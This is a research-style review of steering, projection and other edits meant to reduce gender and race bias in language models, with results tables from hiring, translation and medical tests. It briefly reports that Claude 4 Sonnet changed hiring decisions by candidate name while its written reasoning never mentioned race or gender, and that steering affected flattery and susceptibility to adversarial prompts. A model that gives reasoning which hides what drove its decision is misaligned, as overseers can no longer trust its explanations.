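$$v = \sum_i w_i e_i, \qquad x' = x - \frac{v \cdot x}{v \cdot v}\,v.$$

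Suppose two features have the directions $e_1 = s + g$ and $e_2 = s - g$, where $s$ is what all people share and $g$ is gender. Projecting out both directions would remove $s$ as well as $g$. A classifier that gives them weights of 1 and −1 produces $v = 2g$. The shared part cancels, so projecting out $v$ removes only gender.

Bărbălau and colleagues tested this on photographs of celebrities. They measured gender bias in the images that CLIP retrieved for a text query, and checked whether a classifier could still recognise hair colour. The hair-colour score is for the group on which the classifier did worst, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

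| Edit | Gender bias (KL) | Hair colour, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Sparse features removed | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| All selected encoder directions projected out | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Combined encoder axis projected out | 0.079 | 0.752 |

Using the combined axis preserved almost all the information about hair but reduced bias by only 30%. Projecting out all the selected directions reduced bias by 69% but considerably damaged hair recognition. Removing the sparse features in the usual way left hair recognition little better than chance.

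Some of the lost hair information may itself have indicated gender, since hair colour and style differ between women and men in these photographs. If so, an edit that preserves hair information must also preserve some gender information. Bărbălau and colleagues also note that their method handles only attributes with two values and does not address the risk that reducing one bias will increase another.

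The method preserves shared content better than factual gender. Its axis comes from a classifier that predicts whether a person is male or female, so in a language model the axis would probably include the difference between "sister" and "brother". Projecting it out could preserve the model's information about families but still weaken the link from "sister" to "she".

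## Steering and projection: effects on other kinds of bias and on ability

An edit aimed at gender bias can also change how a model treats age or religion, how often it answers questions at all, and how well it does in subjects unrelated to bias. Most of the experiments described above checked for only one or two of these effects. A few groups have edited models for one purpose and then measured many kinds of behavior. Most of them added a direction to the activations (steering) or removed one (projection).

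### Steering Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early large test. The researchers picked 29 of the millions of sparse features in Claude 3 Sonnet, mostly ones whose descriptions concerned social bias, politics or neutrality. They added each feature's direction at strengths, called steering factors, between −20 and 20. They tested the steered models on BBQ, on multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration, and on two knowledge tests, MMLU (many academic subjects) and PubMedQA (medical research).

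Knowledge scores held up fairly well for all 29 features at steering factors between −5 and 5, but dropped sharply outside that range. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) illustrates this with a feature labeled "gender bias awareness" and a prompt asking the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, the model offered six continuations, five with "she" or "her" and one with "he". At a factor of 5, it gave one continuation with "she" and added that women have historically dominated nursing. At 12, it wrote about men in elementary teaching instead of the nurse.

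On BBQ, raising this feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, although the feature's label doesn't mention age. Someone who turned the feature up, hoping to make the model more alert to gender bias, would have increased both biases.

Anthropic's explanation is that the researchers chose features by the texts on which they are active, and a feature's effect on the output may not match those texts. Arad and colleagues later measured this mismatch as the difference between input and output features. The labels also came from an automated method that captures a feature's topic, but not whether strengthening the feature increases or decreases bias.

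Some features lowered several kinds of bias. Raising "multiple perspectives and balance" from 0 to 5 lowered the overall BBQ bias score by about 3%, with drops of 17% for age and 7% for disability. A "neutrality and impartiality" feature also tended to lower bias in all nine categories, but it slightly reduced accuracy, possibly because the model chose "unknown" more often, which is correct for ambiguous questions and wrong for the others. This explanation is hard to check because Anthropic reports a single accuracy figure for BBQ.

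The researchers also prompted the model to hold one of five views on abortion or immigration, then measured its answers on both topics. The table compares the range of those answers with the effect of steering a "pro-life" feature from −5 to 5.

| Intervention | Answers on its own topic | Answers on the other topic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts about abortion | 12.8% to 83.0% anti-abortion | 16.3% to 51.5% anti-immigration |
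| Prompts about immigration | 4.3% to 55.2% anti-immigration | 29.6% to 51.9% anti-abortion |
| "Pro-life" feature | Anti-abortion up 50 points | Anti-immigration up 21.6 points |

In every row, the effect on the other topic is between 43% and 50% of the effect on the intended one. Prompting was therefore about as specific as steering, as Anthropic also concluded. Views on abortion and immigration tend to go together in people's writing, so pushing a model on one topic may also shift its answers on the other, whatever the method. A cleaner feature would not prevent that. By contrast, a feature about immigrants taking jobs moved the immigration answers by only 3.9 points.

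These numbers are somewhat noisy because the researchers estimated each probability from ten sampled answers. They also steered the model both while it processed the question and while it answered, so some of the side effects may come from steering distorting how the model processed the prompt.

### 160 interventions on ten models

Chand and colleagues ran a more systematic audit. They applied four methods to ten models with one to seven billion parameters, using each method to target gender, race, religion and profession bias in turn. After each of the 160 interventions, they measured all four kinds of bias on StereoSet, which gave 160 evaluations of the targeted category and 480 of the others.

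The combined score, *icat*, improved significantly in 20.6% of the on-target evaluations (about 33) and worsened significantly in 31.5% of the off-target ones (about 151). These percentages leave out the on-target evaluations that got worse and the off-target ones that improved, so they do not show that the harm outweighed the benefit.

On average, the interventions aimed at profession and race lowered the *icat* even in the category they were meant to improve. Those aimed at profession lowered it by 3.16 points for profession, and those aimed at race lowered it by 1.70 points for race and 3.20 for profession.

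The methods differed greatly in how often they lowered the stereotype score in the intended category:

| Method | What it changes | Lowered the stereotype score |
|---|---|---|
| Projection, one layer | Activations in the next-to-last layer | 35.0% |
| Projection, five layers | Activations in the final five layers | 42.5% |
| Prompting | Adds an instruction and examples of unbiased statements | 45.0% |
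| BiasEdit | Weights in the next-to-last layer | 72.5% |

An edit that moved the bias score up or down at random would lower it about half the time. Both kinds of projection lowered it less often than that, so their side effects usually came without any reduction in bias.

BiasEdit trains small networks to adjust the model's weights until stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences are equally likely. It had the advantage of training on StereoSet items, apparently the same ones used in the test. Its results also varied the most. It produced the three largest reductions in stereotyping outside the intended category, but in one of these cases the language modelling score fell by more than 20%. Stereotyping may have fallen in that case because the model had become worse at distinguishing meaningful sentences from meaningless ones.

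### Overlapping concepts or crude edits

Chand and colleagues attribute the side effects to entanglement, meaning that models represent gender, race and religion in overlapping directions because the training text links them. Religion had both the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations when the edit targeted another kind of bias. They suggest this is because Western writing connects religion with ethnicity and gender roles. Gamboa and colleagues' finding that different biases share many neurons is consistent with entanglement, but the StereoSet results have other possible explanations.

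The directions were crude, partly because pairs as short as "He is" and "She is" carry little information about stereotypes. Chand and colleagues also computed each direction from the final layer but removed it from either the layer before or the last five layers. A direction that represents gender in the final layer may partly represent something else four layers earlier.

The number of test items also matters. The audit used 976 items on race, 827 on profession, 242 on gender and only 78 on religion. If the model changes its preference on one religion item, the stereotype score moves by 1.3 points, and *icat* can move by 2.3 points if the language modelling score is 90. One race item can move *icat* by less than 0.2 points. Religion would therefore look unusually sensitive even if an edit disturbed every category equally, as Chand and colleagues acknowledge.

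Some of the harm may have come from the edits making the models worse overall. The profession score fell by almost the same amount whether the edit targeted profession or race, although overlap between the two could also explain this. The language modelling score fell in seven of the ten models, and it generally fell most in the smaller ones.

StereoSet is another source of uncertainty, since critics cited by Chand and colleagues found spelling and grammar mistakes in its items and doubted that all of its stereotypes reflect harmful bias. The audit is good evidence that these methods often have side effects, but much weaker evidence that gender and religion are entangled inside the models. A better test would compare each edit with an edit that lowers the language modelling score equally but acts along an unrelated direction. If gender and religion overlap, removing gender should change the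 religion score more than the unrelated edit does.

### Lower bias from fewer answers

A side effect can also look like an improvement on BBQ. The benchmark's score for ambiguous questions depends partly on how often the model names a person. Weitong Li and colleagues pointed out in *Beyond Bias Scores* (October 2026) that an edit can therefore bring the score closer to zero just by making the model answer "unknown" more often.

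The projection experiment on Qwen2.5-7B used a direction computed from the difference between the model's activations on stereotypical and other answers. The edit subtracted eight times the activation's projection onto this direction. Subtracting the projection once would have removed it, but subtracting it eight times reverses its sign and makes it seven times as large, so the edit is closer to strong steering than to erasure.

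The table shows three of the 11 categories. The column for bias among answers that name someone gives the ambiguous score divided by the share of questions on which the model names someone.

| Category | Ambiguous score | Names someone | Bias among those answers | Disambiguated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender identity | 0.078 → 0.006 | 60.6% → 35.9% | 0.13 → 0.02 | −0.021 → −0.028 |
| Age | 0.344 → 0.101 | 97.9% → 65.2% | 0.35 → 0.15 | 0.007 → 0.027 |
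| Religion | 0.075 → 0.072 | 84.5% → 48.5% | 0.09 → 0.15 | 0.017 → 0.075 |

For gender, the ambiguous score fell by 0.072. If only the answer rate had changed, the score would have fallen by about 0.032, so a little under half of the improvement came from the model answering less often. For religion, the ambiguous score hardly changed, but the answers that named someone became more biased.

The ambiguous score fell in all 11 categories, but the disambiguated score, which leaves out "unknown" answers, fell in only eight. The extra caution also caused mistakes in a sample of 1,500 disambiguated questions, where 20.8% of the answers switched to "unknown", which is always wrong for these questions.

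This problem depends on the model. In Llama-3.2-3B, the same kind of edit barely changed how often the model answered, and the disambiguated score fell in all six categories tested. Changes in the answer rate accounted for more than half of the change in score in only 17% of 99 combinations of settings. Not every improvement on BBQ therefore comes from the model answering fewer questions, but bias scores should still be reported with the share of questions answered.

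The experiment also supports the suspicion that crude directions cause some side effects. The projected direction was nearly perpendicular to the one that most directly changes the model's preference between stereotypical and other answers. A direction calculated from the gradients of the answer scores changed this preference four times as much and distorted the answer rate 14 times less. The researchers had designed this direction not to change the score for "unknown", but gradient directions without that restriction did about as well.

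Prompting was again a strong alternative. On the age questions, a one-line instruction made the model's answers less stereotypical, while projection made the answers that remained slightly more stereotypical.

### What steering costs in ability

*Shifting Perspectives* (Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the better results for steering. They made a vector for each of eight kinds of bias in Mistral 7B Instruct, using 300 pairs of BBQ prompts per vector, and tuned the layer and strength on other BBQ questions. Steering raised average accuracy on new BBQ questions by 12.8%, compared with 8.9% for prompting and 6.2% for fine-tuning on the same data.

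The vectors reduced MMLU accuracy the least of the four methods compared. At the strength that worked best in tuning, accuracy fell by 3.8%. Average gains were smaller on other bias tests, at 8.3% on CLEAR-Bias, which uses adversarial prompts, and 1% on StereoSet.

The gain on BBQ may come partly from the extra caution just described. In one example, the police stop a car carrying two men, David Li and Timothy Schneider, and the model has to say who was driving. Before steering, it named Li. After steering, it correctly answered that it couldn't tell. But the overall accuracy does not show whether the model also became too cautious when the text did identify the person.

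Knowledge tests also miss many side effects. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, tried five steering methods on three models and measured the results with 17 datasets. They summarize the side effects as

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}(y'_d - y_d)^2}$$

where $D$ is the set of datasets outside the area they were steering, and $y_d$ and $y'_d$ are the scores on dataset $d$ before and after. The formula squares the changes, so a large improvement on some unrelated test counts as much as an equally large loss.

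Steering changed reasoning scores by less than 2%, whatever its target. It had much larger effects on behavior such as flattering the user, and on moral and political judgments. Edits aimed at bias reduced it by less than 20% and had unpredictable effects on how often Gemma and Qwen made things up. Reducing one kind of bias could also make another worse. In some tests on Qwen, the answers to BBQ improved, but the model became worse at rejecting openly toxic statements about groups.

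Steering only when a prompt seems relevant can limit such effects, but while this worked well for other goals, it worked poorly for bias. Siu and colleagues think this is because questions about bias look much like ordinary requests, so the steering switched on too often. A simpler precaution was to reject any edit that greatly changed the model's output on ordinary instructions. Without that check, side effects grew sharply in most cases, often more than doubling.

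### Fine-tuned models and related abilities

The same edit may work differently before and after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text-continuing model into an assistant. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues steered both pretrained and fine-tuned models against social bias. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones.

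A combined score can hide this. On StereoSet, for example, an edit that made only the unrelated options less likely would raise the language modelling score. If that score went from 80 to 90 and the stereotype score stayed at 60, the combined score, *icat*, would rise from 64 to 72.

Raedler and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes activations more anisotropic, meaning they concentrate in fewer directions. The representations of unrelated behaviors would then be more likely to overlap. This hypothesis may not hold for every fine-tuned model. But most people use fine-tuned models, so an edit that works on a pretrained model needs to be tested again after fine-tuning.

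A test should also cover whatever is closest to the target, because overlap is most likely to do damage there. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) divides specificity, the extent to which an edit changes only its target, into three parts. The table applies its definitions to gender.

| Kind of specificity | What should stay the same | Example for a gender edit |
|---|---|---|
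| General | Fluency and unrelated abilities | The model can still do arithmetic |
| Control | Closely related behavior | "Sister" still leads to "she" |
| Robust | The related behavior, in unfamiliar conditions | "Sister" still leads to "she" in unusual or misleading prompts |

Of the 12 earlier methods and benchmarks reviewed, only two tested control specificity, and none tested robust specificity. *GKnow* tests control specificity, and zeroing neurons failed that test.

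The researchers ran their own experiments on models that refuse harmless requests. Steering made the models more willing to help and mostly preserved their general ability and their refusal of harmful requests. Yet the models became easier to manipulate with adversarial prompts, even when the researchers had designed the edit to preserve safety. Nobody has run the equivalent test for gender, so an edit that preserves "she" after "sister" in short, simple sentences might still fail in a long story with several characters.

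### Predicting side effects

Knowing in advance which features are safe to steer would save work. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered 300 sparse features in each of four models and measured their stability and collateral spread. Stability is how consistently steering a feature changes the scores for the next token across different texts. Collateral spread is how many features in a later layer the steering disturbs, relative to the size of its effect on those scores.

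For a small push of strength $\alpha$ along a feature's decoder direction $d$, the activation of a later feature $j$ changes by roughly

$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\, \nabla\phi_j(h) \cdot d$$

where $\nabla\phi_j(h)$ is the direction in which feature $j$ is most sensitive. The more of these sensitive directions $d$ overlaps with, the more features it disturbs. This suggests checking how crowded the space around a feature's direction is, which other features are active at the same time, and how many words it makes more or less likely. All of this is known before any steering.

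These measurements predicted side effects better than counting how often a feature is active. On new text, the features that Duan predicted to be clean were more stable and less disruptive in GPT-2 Small. In Pythia-70M, they were reliably better only in stability, and in Llama-3.1-8B only in collateral spread. The method worked least well in Gemma-2-2B. The best predictor differed between models.

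Such a ranking could help someone avoid the worst candidates among several "female" features, but they would still need to test the steered model, because disturbing fewer internal features does not guarantee less biased answers.

Steering can also have side effects when the target concept is not social. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes steering a model that writes medical reports. A language model judged whether each edit had changed the intended content, other content, or both. About 35% of the edits had no visible effect and 27.4% changed both. Overall, other content changed more often than the intended content. The outcome depended heavily on the feature and the report, according to the paper.

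### When other biases fall as well

Side effects can also be helpful. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, fine-tuned models to make similar predictions for prompts that differed only in a person's gender or race. They then measured nine kinds of bias with CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which a score of 50 means no overall preference for the stereotype. These are some of the results for BERT:

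| Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gender (trained) | 58.0 | 50.0 |
| Race (trained) | 58.1 | 47.5 |
| Religion | 71.4 | 43.8 |
| Sexual orientation | 67.9 | 45.2 |
| Nationality | 62.9 | 64.2 |
| Age | 55.2 | 63.2 |

The paper gives results for three English and two French models. If any move closer to 50 counts as an improvement, 26 of the 35 scores in untrained categories improved and nine got worse. Scores in the trained categories, gender and race, improved about as often, with seven of ten moving closer to 50.

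Lan and colleagues infer that different social biases are probably connected inside the models. Such connections could produce both this result and the harm that Chand and colleagues found. Steering by $\beta u$ changes the reading along another direction $q$ by $\beta\,(u \cdot q)$, so knowing that two directions overlap is not enough to tell whether the side effect is good or bad. If $\beta$ is −2, for example, the other reading falls by 0.6 when the two directions have a cosine of 0.3 and rises by 0.6 when the cosine is −0.3.

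Fine-tuning may also have weakened the models' preferences in general, since a model with no preferences would score 50 in every category. Scores on language-understanding tasks barely changed, which is evidence against severe damage. But Lan and colleagues retrained BERT and the other small English models on each task before testing them, so the models could have relearned some of what they had lost.

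A general weakening would be consistent with what *Beyond Model Weights* (2026) reports about diffusion language models, which produce text by filling in many positions over several steps. Debiasing reduced their scores on a version of BBQ, but in most cases the categories with the most bias initially, such as age and physical appearance, still had the most afterward. The training covered word groups from every category, so the broad reduction was intended.

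Sometimes a benefit spreads to other kinds of bias because the method is general. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) taught models procedures from social psychology, such as noticing a stereotype, considering why it may be wrong and replacing it. Bias fell by up to 14.8 percentage points in categories that the training had left out. Most of the improvement across their tests came from having a model revise its own answer by following such a procedure. These procedures apply to age as readily as to gender, so their success is little evidence of whether the two share features in the model.

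Other broad instructions have been less successful. In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) gave three models personalities, including agreeable and honest ones, to test whether a kinder character would make them fairer. The personalities left bias on ambiguous BBQ questions unchanged or made it worse. They changed the tone in which the models wrote about people, but often by a similar amount for every group, so differences between groups did not reliably shrink.

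## How edits change outputs about women, men and other groups

Most bias scores are differences or averages, so they don't show how an edit changed outputs about each group. If an edit makes a model treat women and men alike, the model may now treat women as it used to treat men, men as it used to treat women, or both in some new way.

### Ways to close a gap

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job with identical résumés, and a model recommends interviews for 60 of the women and 50 of the men. An edit could close this ten-point gap in several ways:

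| Result of the edit | Women invited | Men invited | "Undecided" in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| Men's rate rises | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Women's rate falls | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Both groups move to a third answer | 30 | 30 | 40 |

The gap is zero in each of the last three rows, but the number of people who get an interview ranges from 60 to 120. Rejecting everyone would also bring the gap to zero.

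A prompt can lower a model's bias score by making it give every applicant the same answer. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) gave two small models invented applicants whose names suggested their race. Their bias score is the standard deviation of the model's decisions (1 for yes, 0 for no) across four races, averaged over sets of qualifications and multiplied by 100. It is 0 if race never changes the decision, and 50 if the model always accepts two races and rejects the other two. Google's Gemma 2B scored 8.55 on hiring. When the prompt added that the employer did not support affirmative action, the score fell to 0 because the model rejected every applicant. Llama 3.2 3B's score on university admissions fell from 14.20 to 0 after an instruction to ignore race, apparently because it accepted everyone.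 Nguyen and Tan therefore report the change in the acceptance rate next to the bias score.

Averaging over different situations can also hide a gap. If a model favors women by ten points for nursing jobs and men by ten points for engineering jobs, the average gap is zero. Shan and Mueller's race edit reduced bias for engineers and increased it for janitors, so its average effect combines opposite changes.

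### Feminine and masculine translations

Translation makes unequal effects easy to see, because many languages require a gender where English does not. In "The cook prepared a soup for the housekeeper because she helped clean the room", only the pronoun shows that the housekeeper is a woman, and an Italian translation needs either a masculine or a feminine article. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) studied three language models trained for translation, using 1,582 pairs of such sentences that were identical except for "he" or "she".

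They wanted to know which attention heads carry the pronoun's gender to the profession. Each attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel and move different information between words. They ranked the heads by how strongly each attends to the pronoun while the model writes the profession, then set the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero. They tested only sentences that the model had translated correctly before the edit. A translation "flips" if the edited model prefers the article of the wrong gender.

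| Model | Heads removed | Italian: feminine / masculine flips | French: feminine / masculine flips | Spanish: feminine / masculine flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct | 4 to 6 | 74.3% / 9.5% | 79.1% / 4.3% | 74.7% / 6.2% |
| GemmaX2 | 12 to 17 | 49.6% / 8.2% | 51.9% / 8.1% | 51.1% / 5.0% |
| TowerPlus | 7 to 16 | 27.2% / 0.6% | 27.8% / 1.4% | 19.2% / 0.6% |

The removed heads made up 0.4% to 2.5% of each model's total. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads changed very little. A combined score would hide the imbalance between genders. TowerInstruct's average flip rate in Italian is about 42%, far from the rate for either gender.

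Manna and colleagues conclude that the models write the masculine form by default unless a clear signal, such as "she", overrides it. When the researchers used "they" in place of "he" or "she", the models wrote the masculine form for 73% to 93% of the sentences in these three languages.

These figures allow a rough check of the explanation. If an edit removed all the information from the pronoun, feminine sentences should flip about as often as the model chooses the masculine for "they". In TowerInstruct, 74% to 79% of feminine sentences flip, and the model chooses the masculine for "they" 73% to 78% of the time. TowerPlus chooses the masculine most often, around 90% of the time, but its feminine sentences flip far less often, so the pronoun's gender must also reach the profession by other routes. By the same reasoning, 22% to 27% of TowerInstruct's masculine sentences should have flipped,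 but fewer than 10% did. The model may handle "he" partly through other components, a possibility Manna and colleagues say they cannot rule out.

In GemmaX2, the damage also depended on stereotypes. Feminine translations became masculine in 24% to 31% of cases for jobs associated with women, and in 67% to 71% for jobs associated with men. The difference was smaller in TowerInstruct and negligible in TowerPlus.

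Manna and colleagues removed these heads to understand the models, not to debias them. Removing them to make a model ignore gender would instead produce more masculine text, and in GemmaX2 more stereotyped text as well. Better translation does not remove the masculine default either, since TowerPlus still had it despite being the best of the three models at getting both sentences of a pair right.

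### "Woman" and "man" in Gemma-2-2B

*Micro-experiment*, an informal forum post, reports a similar result from a small experiment on an English model, Gemma-2-2B. The writer gave the model the openings "John was a young" and "Mary was a young" and traced how much each internal feature contributed to the next word. Gender features supplied 73.8% of the activation behind "woman" but only 28.8% of that behind "man". These percentages count only the larger contributions and leave out the activation that the features could not explain.

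Steering gave a similar result. Pushing against the female features at a strength of only −0.1 changed "woman" to "man", but pushing against the male features at −0.5 or −1.0 did not produce a word for a woman. The writer infers that the model treats people as male unless female features are active.

This is weak evidence, because it comes from two prompts with one name each, and the writer was unsure whether the percentages were the best measure. Quick checks in other languages suggested a male default in German and French and a female one in Spanish, but commenters pointed out that the grammar of some test sentences already indicated a gender.

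If the default is real, a one-sided edit such as zeroing a "female" feature would move the model's representation of women towards that of men instead of making the model neutral. In the earlier worked example, this edit changed the woman's representation and left most men's alone.

### Interview decisions

The correct decision about a person usually doesn't depend on gender. Karvonen and Marks gave models 111 real résumés for information technology jobs and asked whether to interview each candidate. They changed only the name and pronouns to present each candidate as a Black or white woman or man. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

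With a simple prompt, the gaps between groups were close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and the description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points then appeared in both open models and commercial ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. The models consistently favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gaps remained when the researchers removed the passages about diversity from the description of Meta's culture.

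The models' written reasoning did not show this. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the name and pronouns changed, and it never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning.

To remove the gaps, Karvonen and Marks took one direction for race and one for gender from their separate set of invented decision scenarios. At each layer they took the difference between the two groups' average activations, $r_{+}$ and $r_{-}$, and divided each entry by its standard deviation $\sigma$, so that a few highly variable entries would not dominate. They then scaled the result to length one:

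$$u = \frac{(r_{+} - r_{-})/\sigma}{\lVert (r_{+} - r_{-})/\sigma \rVert}.$$

The researchers clamped both directions to the midpoint between the groups, at every word and in every layer, while the model read a résumé. Averaged over the four instructions, the remaining gaps were typically under one percentage point and always below 2.5 points.

The acceptance rates show how the gaps closed. This table averages the published rates over the four instructions, for prompts with Meta's company description.

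| Model | White | Black | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% → 33.2% | 45.5% → 32.7% | 36.3% → 31.8% | 43.1% → 34.1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% → 66.9% | 58.6% → 67.1% | 52.2% → 66.7% | 54.8% → 67.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2% → 86.5% | 85.1% → 86.9% | 82.1% → 86.1% | 84.2% → 87.3% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5% → 79.5% | 80.7% → 79.1% | 79.4% → 79.5% | 79.8% → 79.1% |

In Mistral, the race gap closed because the model rejected Black candidates it had previously accepted. With one of the instructions, it interviewed 60 of 222 Black candidates, down from 98, and 67 white candidates, up from 66. Gemma-3 12B instead accepted many more people from every group, and white candidates gained most. In Gemma-2 27B, acceptances rose for one race and fell by about as much for the other, which closed the gap.

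Karvonen and Marks say that these changes in acceptance rates mainly reflect the correction of bias. That fits the race results for Mistral and Gemma-2, but not those for Gemma-3 12B. Its rates for both races ended up well above the favored race's earlier rate, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient. This was even clearer in a test with General Motors' company description and the instruction to accept only the top 10%. With one of the anti-bias instructions, the edit raised Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rates from 51% for white candidates and 60% for Black candidates to 80% for both. With the same instructions, it lowered Gemma-2 27B's rates from 55% and 61% to about 46% for each race.

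Averaging over instructions also makes the remaining gaps look smaller. In the Meta test, Gemma-3 12B's average gender gap after the edit was 0.7 points. But with one instruction women were 5.4 points ahead, up from 3.6 before the edit, and with another men were 3.2 points ahead.

The edits only slightly reduced general ability in most of the models. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 0.1 points in Mistral, 0.5 in Gemma-2 27B and 1.1 in Gemma-3 27B, but by 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B, the model whose acceptance rates changed most. With the simple prompts, where there was little bias to remove, average acceptance rates changed by no more than 1.8 points.

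### Why the hiring edit succeeds

The edit closed nearly all of the gap in four models, while the projections that Chand and colleagues tested reduced bias in the intended category less than half the time. Several differences could explain this, but nobody has tested them one at a time.

The hiring task does not require the model to use gender. In the *GKnow* experiments, an edit did damage if it weakened the link from "sister" to "she", but a screening model can lose that link and still judge a résumé well. Karvonen and Marks did not test factual gender. They say they aimed to stop race and gender from influencing decisions, and that the model may still associate nurses with caregiving.

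Removing gender from a representation destroys other information when gender is correlated with something worth keeping, such as profession. The résumé test avoids this problem, the hardest one in theory, because each résumé appeared with both women's and men's names, so gender was unrelated to qualifications. However, the test could miss damage that affects both groups equally. If the gender direction overlapped with care work, clamping it would change how the model judged nursing experience for women and men alike, and no gap would appear. The test was also unlikely to reveal this damage because every résumé was for a job in information technology.

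The method was also better. Longer scenarios that differ only in race and gender should give a cleaner direction than fragments such as "He is" and "She is". Editing every layer makes it harder for a later layer to restore what an earlier edit removed. Clamping seems to have mattered only for the Gemma-3 models, since zeroing worked in preliminary tests on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral.

Finally, the models had 12 to 27 billion parameters, compared with one to seven billion in Chand and colleagues' audit. Larger models may keep gender more separate from other content.

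### From one task to another

An edit is much more useful if a direction found in one task works in others. Karvonen and Marks derived their directions from invented scenarios, but the directions also worked on real résumés with two different company descriptions. They worked even when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. Without the edit, Mistral favored candidates from two historically Black colleges over those from two mostly white ones by an average of 7.6 points. With the edit, it favored candidates from the mostly white colleges by about one point.

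Nguyen and Tan had less success. They looked for a race subspace, meaning a set of directions that together carry race. Their method takes two applicants, a source $s$ and a target $t$, and replaces the part of the target's activation that lies in the subspace $R$ with the source's:

$$h'_t = P_R^{\perp} h_t + P_R h_s$$

where $P_R$ keeps only what lies inside the subspace and $P_R^{\perp}$ keeps only what lies outside it. Training adjusts the subspace until the model decides as it would have if the target had had the source's name. On new pairs, the swapped activations gave the same decision as a swapped name in 74% to 85% of cases.

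Averaging the part of the model's representation inside the subspace over a batch of applicants gave every applicant the same value there. This reduced Gemma's bias by 37% to 57%. Editing with the subspace from university admissions also reduced bias in hiring. But changing the format of the admissions prompt, or stating the applicant's race outright, could make the edit fail. Results in Llama were weaker.

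The size of Nguyen and Tan's subspace may be part of the reason. It had 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, so it could have included many details specific to the training prompt. Karvonen and Marks used a single direction per attribute, averaged over many scenarios, which leaves less room for such details. The two studies also used models of different sizes, and Nguyen and Tan's had two and three billion parameters.

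*Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) describes a way to compute gender directions without labeled texts, by weighting each prompt according to the probabilities the model assigns. Editing the model with these directions reduced gender bias on the task they were computed from and showed some potential for reducing it on other tasks.

Removing a group attribute may be the wrong aim in some tasks. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) argues that models trained to avoid bias can become more biased in subtle ways because they stop representing "black" and "white" as references to race. Adding a clearer representation of race to the early layers of Llama 3 8B reduced this implicit bias. So an edit that weakens a model's representation of race might reduce the gap in interview rates but increase bias elsewhere.

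### Medical tests

Medicine is a harder test than hiring because race and gender are sometimes relevant to a diagnosis. Edits have worked well in medicine when the model had to invent a patient. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025), OLMo-7B wrote short case histories for conditions such as multiple sclerosis. The researchers copied a "male" activation pattern into the model at the word "sclerosis". At normal strength this did not change the patient's gender, but at twice the strength or more it made every patient male. In the paper's example, the rest of the history changed little.

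Ahsan and Wallace had similar success with race, using the sparse feature for Black identity whose mixed responses were described earlier. Before any edit, Gemma 2 made the patient Black in 88% of the cocaine abuse cases it invented. Instructing it to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%, and zeroing the feature lowered it to 46%. For high blood pressure in pregnancy, the share fell from 85% to 71% with the instruction and to 52% with the edit. These figures don't show how far the share should fall, because some conditions are more common among Black patients.

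The edit was much less useful on realistic tasks. Ahsan and Wallace gave the models hospital notes that were identical except for the patient's stated race, and asked whether the patient was at risk of a condition. They also asked whether patients in other scenarios should receive pain medication. Zeroing seven to nine race features changed the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" by less than 3%. It left the racial gap unchanged in three of five tests and reduced it slightly in the other two. A simple instruction reduced the gap in four tests, but overcorrected in the one about cocaine abuse.

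They suggest that race is spread more widely in realistic notes and more entangled with clinical information. If so, removing more of it could also remove information the model needs for the diagnosis.

When Ahsan and Wallace strengthened the feature for Black identity, the share of patients whom the model judged likely to become belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller Gemma model and 80 points in the larger one. Strengthening features for white identity changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. Averaging the two edits would hide that almost all the harm fell on one group.

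In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) changed one gender word in the prompts for hospital discharge summaries and asked Llama 3.1 8B about 16 diseases for which they considered gender irrelevant. The diagnosis changed in 9.7% of cases for gout and 53.5% for high blood pressure. These percentages do not show whether women or men were more likely to get the diagnosis.

Two existing steering methods helped little. Contrastive activation addition, which adds the average difference in activations between two groups of prompts, corrected only three more answers than it spoiled. FairSteer, which steers only when a classifier detects bias, corrected 19 more than it spoiled. On the same test documents, the researchers' method corrected 146 more than it spoiled.

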